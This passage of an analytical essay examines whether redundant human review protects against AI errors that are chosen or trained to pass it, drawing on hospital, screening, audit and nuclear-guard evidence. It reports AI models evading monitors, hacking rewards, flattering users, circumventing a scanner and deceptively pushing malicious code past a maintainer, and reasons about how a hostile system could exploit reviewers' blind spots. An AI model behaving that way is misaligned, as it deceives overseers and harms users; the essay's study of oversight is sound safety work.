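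Six cases show that such behaviour occurs, but not how common it is. We can still only infer from separate abilities that a system at work would study a particular reviewer and place errors where she won't look. The warnings from inside the laboratories are also inferences. In Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026), a researcher who works on these systems predicts that future models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

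A model may have a low rate of detected misbehaviour because it rarely misbehaves or because it conceals misbehaviour well, and the rate alone cannot show which. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 per cent of the cases, giving 80 flags. Astra would get 40 flags if it misbehaved 50 times and the monitor caught the same share, or if it misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught only 40 per cent.

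Better behaviour is the more likely explanation, since OpenAI had seen Astra evade monitors mainly when told to. But OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, so the improvement is probably somewhat smaller than the flags suggest.

The same doubt applies to attempts to train concealment away. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training two models to consult principles against deception before acting. In controlled tests, covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and the models may have become better at recognising tests. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates Reward Hacking and Obfuscated Cheating in Advanced AI Systems* (2025) records another risk, that punishing a model for behaviour that a monitor detects can teach it to hide that behaviour.

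### When training removes more errors than it hides

Training can raise a reviewer's miss rate and still protect users, provided that it reduces errors by a larger factor.

In the corrected question-answering experiment, RLHF reduced wrong answers from 51 to 28 per cent. Suppose people's miss rate had risen from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent, as it did in Wen and colleagues' version with the same kind of reward. Out of 100 answers, about 24 errors would have got past the reviewer before training and about 20 afterwards. With an unchanged miss rate, only 13 would have got through after training, so selection would have cancelled more than half of the benefit, but not all of it. This estimate is rough because it combines two different experiments, and the true rise in the miss rate may well have been smaller.

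Better ratings reduce the harm from selection because training then rewards fewer errors. In the example with 100 programs, if the rater gets help and misses two errors instead of four, the trained model's error rate falls to 2 in 62, or 3.2 per cent, about half what it was. Wen and colleagues' result with actual correctness as the reward is consistent with this.

Some developers also seem to have made reward hacking rare, at least in tests. The security company Gray Swan measured how often models exploited a scoring system instead of doing the task. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that, across 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan funds these public assessments itself, according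 to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. These differences suggest that reward hacking depends heavily on how a developer trains its models. But thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested, so its rate in real work could be higher.

AI systems can help raters by criticising answers, writing test cases, splitting up a task or debating each other. Raters could then catch more of the errors that training would otherwise reinforce. However, Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of such help had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones that matter here. Help can also make raters less accurate, as in Shi and colleagues' study, where raters who saw a model's suggested answers did worse on the questions the model got wrong.

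Later review by the same people adds little, even when they have good assistance. If developers train a model on the approval of a rater and her AI critic, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that both miss. The critic's help will leave fewer errors, but the same rater and critic will catch hardly any of them.

OpenAI has also used AI judges to look for misbehaviour that earlier checks missed. According to its alignment blog, the judges searched past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood worsened, then looked for a cause in the model's behaviour. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain misbehaviour. OpenAI does not train the model to improve users' moods, so training does not directly favour errors that this search would miss. But the search would probably miss much of the flattery in the GPT-4o update, because users who enjoy flattery have no reason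 to become unhappy.

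## How well human checkers catch accidental errors and concealed ones

Hospitals, airports and accounting firms relied on human checkers long before AI developers did. A nurse who checks a colleague's drug dose is looking for an accidental error, whereas an airport screener may be looking for something a passenger has hidden. The two jobs differ in many other ways, so comparing their miss rates can't isolate the effect of concealment. But these fields show how well checks work in practice and who finds errors that somebody has tried to hide.

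### Two nurses for one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to verify high-risk drugs before a patient receives them. For their review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) searched five databases for studies of whether this works. In an editorial on the review, Pfeiffer (2020) counts 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of those three found that double checks reduced errors. According to PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, no study found a difference in harm to patients.

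Replying in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, ISMP agreed that there were few good studies but saw no reason for hospitals to give up independent double checks if they use them judiciously. That is reasonable, since ten weak studies don't show that a check is useless. Still, ISMP does not consider double checks an especially strong protection. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* notes that ISMP ranks them, together with checklists, fourth among seven ways of reducing errors.

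The same paper cites an older comparison, which found 2.98 errors per 1,000 drugs with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two. If everything else was equal, the second nurse stopped only 29 per cent of the errors the first let through. In the pharmacists' experiments with planted errors, an independent checker found 93 to 97 per cent of them. A second nurse that good would have cut the rate to about 0.15 per 1,000.

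One likely reason for the gap is that the second check is seldom independent. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital. The observers recorded whether each double check was independent or *primed*, meaning that one nurse told the other something that might influence the check.

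Most nurses followed the rule requiring a double check, but the two nurses rarely checked independently. Errors were no less frequent or serious after primed double checks than after single checks. A double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

Double checks did seem to help in one situation, when nurses did them even though the rules didn't require it. Errors were then less likely and less serious, according to a summary by Patient Safety Learning. These nurses may have wanted a real second opinion, or they may have been more careful in general, and an observational study can't easily separate the two explanations.

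*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses skip or shorten these checks, points out that a double check documented in hospital records may not have been independent. The obstacles it lists include interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms and the lack of a second nurse. Nurses may also see little need for the check. Because nurses so rarely carry out independent double checks, the evidence from hospitals shows little about how well the checks work and more about how a rule requiring them is followed in practice.

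### Replacing the second radiologist

Mammography offers better evidence because a large randomised trial, MASAI, has compared two ways of checking mammograms. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, for half the women, a commercial AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

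Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, give the final results for 105,934 women who joined between April 2021 and December 2022. Their main measure was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one:

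| | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading did not increase interval cancers by more than 20 per cent, and it succeeded. There were 12 per cent fewer interval cancers with AI, but chance could easily explain the difference, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more.

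Two radiologists together missed about 26 per cent of the cancers by this measure. The figure overstates their errors, since some interval cancers were probably invisible or not yet there at screening.

The improvement in the share of cancers found also needs careful interpretation. The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, which fits the 29 per cent increase reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. But although screening with AI found 76 more cancers, there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may still help the women, but two years of follow-up is too short to show whether it does.

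Radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do, with about 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of two. For most women, the trial replaced the second human reader with a different kind of check, and the overall results were at least as good. The trial can't separate the effect of the AI's scores from the effect of its marks. Automation bias may have led some radiologists to overlook cancers that the AI had not marked, but if so, the harm was too small to cancel the benefit.

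Where a tumour grows doesn't depend on where a particular radiologist tends to look, and tumours won't change in response to a new screening method. The miss rate in one group of women should therefore be a fair guide to the rate in the next, as long as the patients and equipment are similar.

### Weapons at the airport

A person smuggling a weapon chooses where to hide it. In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests, a miss rate of 96 per cent.

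In 2017 the department's inspector general announced that a new round of covert tests had found weaknesses in the screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, but kept the failure rate classified. A source told ABC News that it was around 80 per cent. Even if that is right, screening may not have improved, because the new tests may have been easier.

Seventy tests are enough to rule out luck as the explanation for the first result. If they had been a random sample of smuggling attempts, the true miss rate would very probably have been between 88 and 99 per cent. But the investigators picked the items, hiding places and airports, and a typical smuggler may be less skilled or know less about the procedures. The tests therefore measure how screening performs against these testers, not what share of all weapons passengers bring to airports gets through.

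Concealment explains only part of the 96 per cent miss rate. People searching for a T among Ls in the laboratory missed far fewer, but they knew that a T would often be there. Airport screeners can work for months without encountering a bomb, and their machines may not show one when it is there.

The covert tests ended at the checkpoint, so they left out anyone who might have stopped an attacker later. In 2001 and again in 2009, screening missed a man who brought explosives onto an aircraft. Each man failed to detonate his explosives properly, and passengers and crew overpowered him.

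### Why auditors expect to miss fraud

International Standard on Auditing 240 (ISA 240), which sets out an auditor's responsibilities for fraud, states that an auditor is more likely to miss a material misstatement caused by fraud than one caused by accidental error. A misstatement is material if it is large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. According to the standard, this is because people who commit fraud may go to great lengths to hide it. They may forge documents, leave transactions out of the books or lie to the auditor. If several of them work together, they can supply false evidence that appears to confirm the same story.

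An auditor who compares an invoice with a delivery note will usually catch an accidental mistake in either one. If the same person forged both, or two people agreed on what to write, comparing them won't reveal the fraud.

ISA 240 gives a reason, not a measurement. The largest collection of cases comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against their own employers, in 143 countries and territories. These are some of the ways in which the frauds first came to light:

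| First sign of the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| A tip | 43% |
| Internal audit | 15% |
| Management review | 13% |
| Accident | 4% |
| External audit | 2% |

At the time of the fraud, 83 per cent of the victims had external auditors examining their financial statements. Those auditors were the first to find about one fraud in 40 at the organisations they audited. Twice as many came to light by accident. Frauds found by an external audit had typically been going on for 18 months, compared with 12 months for those revealed by a tip.

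These figures make external auditors look worse than they are. Ninety per cent of the cases involved theft or misuse of the employer's assets. The median loss in these cases was $100,000, which may be far too little to make a large company's accounts materially wrong. Only 6 per cent involved false financial statements, the kind of fraud external auditors are mainly there to find. The survey also relied on fraud examiners' own cases, and only 2 per cent of respondents were external auditors, compared with 22 per cent who were internal auditors.

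More seriously, ACFE could count only frauds that somebody had found. Each respondent described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and the investigation had to be complete, with the culprit reasonably certain. If only one fraud in ten is ever found, tips reveal about 4 per cent of all frauds instead of 43. The data therefore can't provide a miss rate for auditors or anyone else. The survey also doesn't count accidental errors in the same accounts, so it can't test ISA 240's claim that auditors miss fraud more often than accidental errors.

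It does offer some evidence about how fraud gets past ordinary controls. More than half of the cases involved a lack of controls or someone overriding existing ones. Frauds with three or more perpetrators had a median loss of $324,000, almost six times the median for a single perpetrator, possibly because colleagues who should have checked one another's work were helping to hide the theft. But bigger frauds may also need more people.

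Organisations that held surprise audits had median losses 50 per cent lower than those that did not, and found fraud in half the time. An employee who knows when the auditors are coming can alter the books beforehand to hide fraud. But organisations that hold surprise audits may also be better run in other ways, and this comparison doesn't allow for that.

### A backdoor that slowed down logins

Most versions of the Linux operating system include XZ Utils, a free, open-source program for compressing data. Somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to it for about two years and became a *maintainer*, one of the people who decide which proposed changes to accept. In early 2024 this person released versions of the program with a hidden backdoor that could let an attacker take control of other people's computers over the internet.

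Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was testing database software when he noticed that remote logins to his machine were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March 2024. Several test versions of Linux already contained the backdoor, but most versions in everyday use did not.

Code review could not have caught the backdoor, because the person responsible for reviewing new code had put it there. Other checks had come close: the first version with the backdoor caused errors in an automatic testing tool, and Jia Tan released a second version meant to stop them. Freund's discovery depended on his curiosity about a half-second delay and on flaws in the backdoor that a more careful author might have removed.

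We can't tell from one famous discovery how many other backdoors exist. If Freund had ignored the delay, this one might have spread to a large share of the world's servers, and nobody would now be counting it as caught or missed.

### When the author of the malicious code was an AI agent

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to slip code past a human reviewer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well seven models could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It had given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse. AISI examined the records of all 122 runs and found that in ten of them agents had gone beyond the task and taken a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations (*Incident Report*, 2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions.

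In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and persuade the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. According to AISI, the agent used deception to pursue its task without ever being told to deceive anyone.

Reuters (2026) found that someone outside the designated check had raised the alarm. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, was looking for projects to work on after being turned down for more than 20 internships. He noticed the malicious change and posted a public warning. The agent insisted that the code was harmless, and its arguments made Demir wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to check his suspicions and then stood by them. The maintainer eventually agreed with him and rejected the change "for security reasons".

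Nobody knows whether the maintainer would have rejected the code without Demir's warning, and Reuters could not reach the maintainer to ask. Stopping the code may have taken both people, since the maintainer had the power to reject it and Demir, who had no role in the project, supplied the reason.

Language models often share mistakes, and the chatbot, Claude, came from the same company as the agent. But the agent was presenting harmful code as harmless, not making a mistake that a similar model would repeat, and a model not involved in the deception could still recognise what the code did. One conversation is too little to show how reliably that works.

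AISI discovered the behaviour through its general security monitoring, which it had not designed for this purpose. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, the monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Staff stopped the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitor on the evaluation itself, though one might have blocked the agent sooner.

AISI concludes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. It also warns against drawing strong conclusions from a few events under unusual conditions, and it could not establish how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. AISI had an advantage over fraud investigators because it held the agents' records and could search them for attempts that no outsider had noticed. Even so, a single attempt of this kind is not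 enough to estimate a miss rate for maintainers.

### Catches that nobody had planned

Freund and Demir both found malicious code, although looking for it was not their job. Most tips in the fraud survey also came from people with no formal checking role, with 55 per cent from employees, 21 per cent from customers and 11 per cent from suppliers. These examples could suggest, but do not show, that designated checks catch few concealed errors.

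News coverage exaggerates the pattern, however. If maintainers reject 99 malicious changes out of 100 and a stranger spots the last one after its release, only the stranger's discovery makes headlines. The 99 rejections may leave only a few lines on a website, and some maintainers may never have realised that the code they rejected was malicious.

Part of the pattern is still real, because people who hide an error prepare for the checks they know about. Jia Tan gained control of the review, and a dishonest bookkeeper knows which documents the auditor will ask for. But they can't prepare for everyone who might notice the error. Jia Tan could not have foreseen that an engineer working on a database would measure the login time.

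Unplanned catches are hard to rely on, because nobody can measure their miss rate in advance or notice when they stop happening. Organisations can at least make it easier to report them to someone who can act. In the ACFE survey, organisations with a hotline or another formal way to report suspicions found fraud after a median of 11 months and lost $100,000, compared with 17 months and $150,000 for those without one. The difference may partly reflect better management overall, but a hotline doesn't require anyone to predict where the fraud will be or which employee will find it by chance.

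## The argument for redundant human review, premise by premise

A company can require an engineer to review everything its AI system writes, but it can't arrange for a stranger to find the system's errors by chance. People who recommend such review may claim that it reduces risk by a known fraction, or only that it reduces risk. The stronger claim depends on a premise that is false when errors are chosen to pass review.

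### The strong argument

Suppose tests have shown that an engineer catches 70 per cent of errors in code. The strong argument for having her review an AI system's work is as follows:

1. The system makes some errors that would do harm.
2. The engineer catches 70 per cent of errors.
3. She catches the same share of this system's harmful errors.
4. Adding her review weakens no other check.
5. Her review therefore reduces the risk of harm by 70 per cent.

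The argument also assumes that nothing takes effect without her approval, and that the errors she misses do no more harm on average than the ones she catches.

OpenAI states the general idea more loosely in *How we think about safety and alignment*: "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy." It gives no figure, so the sentence doesn't commit OpenAI to the strong argument.

The first two premises are the easiest to defend. AI systems make harmful errors, and a company can measure how many errors of a given kind its own engineer catches.

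### Whether the catch rate carries over

The strong argument fails at the step of applying that measured rate to the AI system's errors. If training or deliberate concealment has selected those errors, a disproportionate share will be ones the reviewer misses. Even without such selection, they may be harder to catch than the errors in the test.

In July 2026 OpenAI described a model that worked on long tasks and got around a scanner meant to restrict it. The model stated its intention to circumvent the scanner, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. OpenAI concluded that such a model can learn an approval system's blind spots and work around them to achieve its goals. The case shows that a system can exploit a check's weakness without trying to hide what it is doing. Because the scanner was automatic, the case doesn't show whether the model could also have got past a human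 reviewer.

The catch rate would carry over if the engineer missed errors only through lapses of attention, and every error was equally likely to fall during one. Few reviewers are likely to meet that condition, since most people know some parts of their work better than others.

Suppose instead that the engineer misses 30 per cent of ordinary errors and all selected ones, and that selected errors make up 20 per cent of the total. Out of 100 errors, she stops 56 of the 80 ordinary ones and none of the 20 selected ones, so her review stops 56 per cent of errors, not 70.

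The reduction in harm may be much smaller. If a selected error does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the 100 errors would do 80 + 200 = 280 units of harm without review. She prevents 56 units, or 20 per cent. The result depends heavily on how common selected errors are:

| Selected errors as a share of all errors | Errors that review stops | Harm that review prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 70% |
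| 5% | 66.5% | 46% |
| 20% | 56% | 20% |
| 50% | 35% | 6% |

When selected errors are only 5 per cent of the total, the share of errors stopped barely changes, but review prevents less than half of the harm. A company that counts errors without weighing them by harm could easily miss this.

The factor of ten is only an assumption. Errors selected by training may be no worse than others, because training reinforces any error the rater misses, whether serious or trivial. But a system that hides a fault on purpose is more likely to have chosen a serious one.

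The company could try to defend the strong argument by measuring the engineer's catch rate on the system's own errors. It would need another way to find the errors she missed, such as a much slower inspection by people with different expertise. The count would omit any error that the inspectors also missed, so her measured catch rate would be too high. The company would also have to repeat the measurement whenever further training changed the system's errors.

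### The weak argument

The weak argument doesn't require a catch rate. If the reviewer would catch some harmful error that the other checks miss, and adding her weakens none of them, the risk falls. This is valid whatever the correlation between the checks, but it doesn't establish whether the risk falls by half or by a millionth.

The miss rates alone put limits on the benefit. If one check misses a share a of errors and another misses a share b of the same errors, then

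max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(a, b).

Suppose automatic tests miss 10 per cent of errors and the engineer misses 30 per cent. Out of 1,000 errors, the tests miss 100 and she misses 300. If she misses all 100 that the tests miss, her review adds nothing to the tests, and 10 per cent of errors get past both checks. That share falls to zero if she catches all 100, and it is 3 per cent if the checks fail independently.

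These limits still apply when something selects the errors, as long as a and b are the miss rates for the errors that arrive. If the system sends only errors the engineer always misses, b is 100 per cent and the upper and lower limits both equal the tests' miss rate, so her review stops nothing that the tests let through.

The weak argument's main condition is easy to meet for accidental errors. Physicians gave the right diagnosis in about a third of the cases an AI missed. Zöller and colleagues also found that combining physicians' diagnoses with language models' gave more accurate results than either group's diagnoses alone. Experienced engineers very likely catch some accidental faults that automatic tests miss.

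An adversary can make the same condition false for its own errors by submitting only errors that every check misses. The engineer would still be worth having to catch accidental errors. But if a company hired her mainly to stop a deceptive system, she would help with that only if her presence restricted what the system could do.

### When the less accurate checker is the better addition

When errors are selected, the most accurate available checker may not be the best one to add. In the earlier example, a check missed 5 per cent of easy errors, 55 per cent of hard ones and 10 per cent of accidental errors overall. Suppose this is an AI checker, and the company can add either a similar AI checker or a person who misses 30 per cent of errors. All the selected errors are hard:

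| Second check | Its own miss rate, accidental errors | Both miss, accidental errors | Both miss, selected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A checker like the first | 10% | 3.25% | 30.25% |
| A person who lapses on 30% of all errors | 30% | 3% | 16.5% |
| A person with a blind spot for 30% of errors, known to the adversary | 30% | 3% | 55% |

The person who misses errors through lapses makes three times as many mistakes as the second AI checker but is the better choice in both columns. The second AI checker catches mostly easy errors, which the first checker would have caught anyway. The person is just as likely to catch a hard error as an easy one, so only 0.55 × 0.30, or 16.5 per cent, of selected errors get past both checks.

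In the last row, the person's blind spot covers 30 per cent of easy errors and 30 per cent of hard ones. On accidental errors, this person gets the same results as the one who lapses. But an adversary who knows the blind spot will send only hard errors within it, and 55 per cent of these will get through, the same share as with no second check.

Dung and Mai similarly argue that AI safety researchers should often prioritize a technique that fails more often but whose failures are less correlated with those of the others.

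The example favours the person, because people usually struggle with hard errors too. On selected errors, the person is the better choice only if they miss fewer than 55 per cent of the hard ones. A company would have to test people on hard errors directly, since someone who misses 30 per cent of errors overall could still miss every hard one.

### Whether a reviewer weakens the other checks

The strong and weak arguments both assume that adding a reviewer does not make the other checks worse. The best-known challenge to this kind of assumption concerns guards at nuclear sites. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American experts and officials called for more guards, but Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding them could make the sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his three reasons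 at length.

One reason is that an extra component can cause all the others to fail. Sagan compares this to an aircraft engine that catches fire and destroys the other engines. He assumes that 40 per cent of engine failures do this. If each engine fails on one flight in 100, an aircraft with one engine is lost on 1 per cent of flights, one with two engines on about 0.8 per cent, and one with three on about 1.2 per cent. The equivalent among guards is a new recruit who is working for the terrorists.

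A code reviewer can create the same danger if approving changes requires giving her an account that can alter the program or switch off a test. Anyone who steals her password or persuades her to misuse the account can then get around checks that previously blocked them. The backdoor in XZ Utils came from someone who had earned the right to approve changes.

Another of Sagan's reasons is *social shirking*, in which people take less care because they expect others to make up for it. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes two aviation studies in which pairs of people detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did. It also describes studies in which people who had to verify automatic decisions at a chemical plant checked fewer of them when they worked in pairs. In one of these, the number of decisions that at least one partner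 checked did not differ significantly from the number that one person checked alone. The partners in all these studies worked at the same time, whereas a code reviewer usually starts after the tests have finished.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's model of shirking depends on an arbitrary assumption. A single guard is 75 per cent effective in the model, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn compared this with models in which each added guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 or 5 per cent of its current value. If guards otherwise succeed or fail independently, the three assumptions give these chances that at least one guard succeeds:

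| Guards | Each addition costs 15 points | Each addition costs 15 per cent | Each addition costs 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn considers the percentage models more plausible, since many sites employ large numbers of guards and their managers evidently don't think six guards are useless. He adds that extra guards can make each other more effective. Guards who might run away if they expected to lose may stay and fight as part of a larger force. With more staff, a site can also require two people for any task that a single traitor could turn into a disaster. Similarly, an engineer who reviews code may notice that an important test is missing.

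Even Sagan's pessimistic version favours a second guard. According to Bunn, Sagan never recommended against larger guard forces and only showed that their size needs careful thought. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms in *How a System Backfires*. With infiltration by traitors, adding guards first raised security and then lowered it. Shirking wasted effort and made the damage from infiltration worse. But the infiltration result assumes that supervisory capacity stays fixed as the number of guards grows, so the simulation shows what follows from Sagan's ideas but doesn't test whether real guards behave that way.

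For ordinary errors, a second check can help even if it makes people much less careful with the tests. If tests miss 10 per cent of errors and the engineer independently misses 30 per cent, the two together do worse than the original tests alone only if the tests' miss rate rises above 33 per cent. For selected errors that she always misses, any loss of care over the tests increases the number that get through.

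Suppose that programmers write fewer tests because they know an engineer will read the code, and the tests' miss rate doubles from 10 to 20 per cent. Out of 100 errors, 80 are ordinary and 20 are selected, with ten times the harm:

| | Careful tests, no review | Weaker tests and review |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors that get through | 8 | 4.8 |
| Selected errors that get through | 2 | 4 |
| All errors that get through | 10 | 8.8 |
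| Harm | 28 | 44.8 |

The company sees fewer errors after it introduces review, but the harm has risen by 60 per cent. If the selected errors stay hidden, the company may see only the 40 per cent fall in ordinary errors.

Sagan's remaining reason is *overcompensation*, meaning that people take more risks because they trust the extra protection. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986. A joint in one of its booster rockets had two rubber seals (O-rings), so that the second would hold if the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, worried that cold weather would affect the first seal. According to Sagan, all four of the company's senior managers dropped their support for a delay after an official reminded them of the second seal, but the cold stiffened both seals.

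Other accounts of the launch decision put more weight on schedule pressure, or on an engineering culture that had come to accept warning signs as normal. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, overcompensation alone did not make security worse, but it left the system more vulnerable to a failure that affected every guard. A company that gives an AI system riskier work because an engineer will review it takes the same risk as the managers if the engineer and the tests share a blind spot.

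### When the reviewer has the last word

A reviewer who can only block an action can't turn correct work into a harmful error, unless the block itself does harm. Many reviewers can also change the result. A doctor may replace an AI's correct diagnosis with a wrong one, and an engineer may approve a program that a test correctly rejected.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools results from 106 experiments that measured how people, AI systems and the two together performed on the same task. People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the combinations. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone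 by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues describe, show the difference. They used the same design and AI systems of equal accuracy:

| Task | AI alone correct | People alone correct | Together correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Adding people raised the error rate on hotel reviews from 27 to 31 per cent. They may well have corrected some of the AI's errors, but they must then have changed even more of its correct answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the problem will affect more kinds of work as AI systems improve.

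The shortfall remains with newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 420 papers on generative AI. People again did better with AI than without it. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, or 0.20 with outliers removed. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked small samples themselves and had another company's model check others, but they warn that models from different companies may make similar errors.

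If average accuracy is all that matters, these results are strong evidence against giving a person the final say wherever the AI is more accurate. They are much weaker evidence against a reviewer who can only block. How people's judgment enters the decision also matters. When Zöller and colleagues combined diagnoses by calculation instead of letting a physician choose, including physicians' diagnoses improved the result.

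Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure. Vaccaro and colleagues note that people may be worth including, even where AI is more accurate on average, if they prevent rare but very harmful errors. Suppose an AI makes 27 errors in 100 decisions, and one of them does ten times as much harm as each of the others. The total harm is 26 + 10 = 36. If a person prevents the worst error but raises the number of errors to 31, the harm falls to 31. If the worst error is one the person can't spot, however, it remains among the 31 and the harm rises to 30 + 10 = 40.

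People might do better if they could learn when the AI is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies that told people whether their decisions had been right, though the evidence is tentative. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results when people received this feedback and worse results when they didn't. But a reviewer can't receive feedback about a concealed error until somebody discovers it, so feedback is likely to help most with the errors that are least well hidden.

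AutoAnalysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Dividing the work this way can give each part to whoever does it best, but if nobody reviews the AI's part, the company has given up a check on it.

### Whether blind spots limit the harm

Defenders of review can reply that forcing an adversary to choose errors the reviewer will miss is itself a benefit. Suppose a hostile AI system could delete a company's customer database, doing 100 units of harm, or introduce a small billing fault, doing ten. The engineer would always notice the deletion but never the fault. The system would delete the database if nobody reviewed its work, but because she does, it introduces the fault instead. Her review reduces the harm by 90 per cent even though she catches no errors.

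This is a serious objection to judging review only by the errors it catches. The earlier calculation, in which review prevented 20 per cent of the harm, assumed that the system would make the same errors without a reviewer. If it would make worse errors without one, review prevents more than 20 per cent of the harm.

Bunn's criticism of Sagan supports this way of valuing a check. He notes that guards who are highly effective against three attackers may be hopeless against ten, so a single percentage for their effectiveness means little. American regulators instead specify how strong an attack each kind of nuclear site must be able to defeat. A larger guard force may add little against a small attack but make it possible to defeat a bigger one. The corresponding measure for a person reviewing an AI's work is how much harm the worst error she would miss could do.

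The reply depends on the system responding to her presence. A system that plans around its reviewer would behave differently if she left. But if her ratings during training have already removed the errors she would catch, those errors won't return just because nobody reviews the finished system's work. They could return if the system keeps learning or meets new kinds of work.

It also requires the errors the engineer misses to be less harmful than the ones she catches. This may be true of payments, if she examines every large one and ignores small ones. It is less likely for software, where a well-hidden change like the XZ Utils backdoor can expose every customer's data. If the worst error she would miss also does 100 units of harm, the system can do just as much harm while avoiding the errors she would notice.

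Small harms can also add up. If the engineer checks only payments above $10,000, a system can still move almost $1 million in 100 smaller payments. OpenAI noted, in discussing the model that got around the scanner, that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. It paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its safeguards to monitor whole sequences of actions. A limit on the daily payment total would provide some of the same protection, because it would cap the harm even if the engineer missed every payment.

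How long a fault goes unnoticed matters for the same reason. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic warns that trusting misaligned models could let them sabotage work in ways that nobody notices or can undo. If the billing fault does its ten units of harm every month and goes unnoticed for ten months, it will have done as much damage as deleting the database would have done at once.

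## What keeps a check useful when errors are chosen to pass it

A company can't remove a reviewer's blind spots by asking her to be more careful, but it can make them harder to find and harder to exploit. Checks hold up better against selected errors if they have some of these features:

- Their results stay out of the process that produces the errors.
- Nobody can predict when they will come or what they will cover.
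- Attempts to pass them are few and leave a trace.
- They use evidence that the system doesn't control.
- They look for what the other checks miss.

### Keeping the results out of training

When a model is rewarded for a rater's approval, the errors that remain after training are the ones she misses. A reviewer whose verdicts are never used in training doesn't cause this selection, but the benefit of keeping them out is easy to misjudge.
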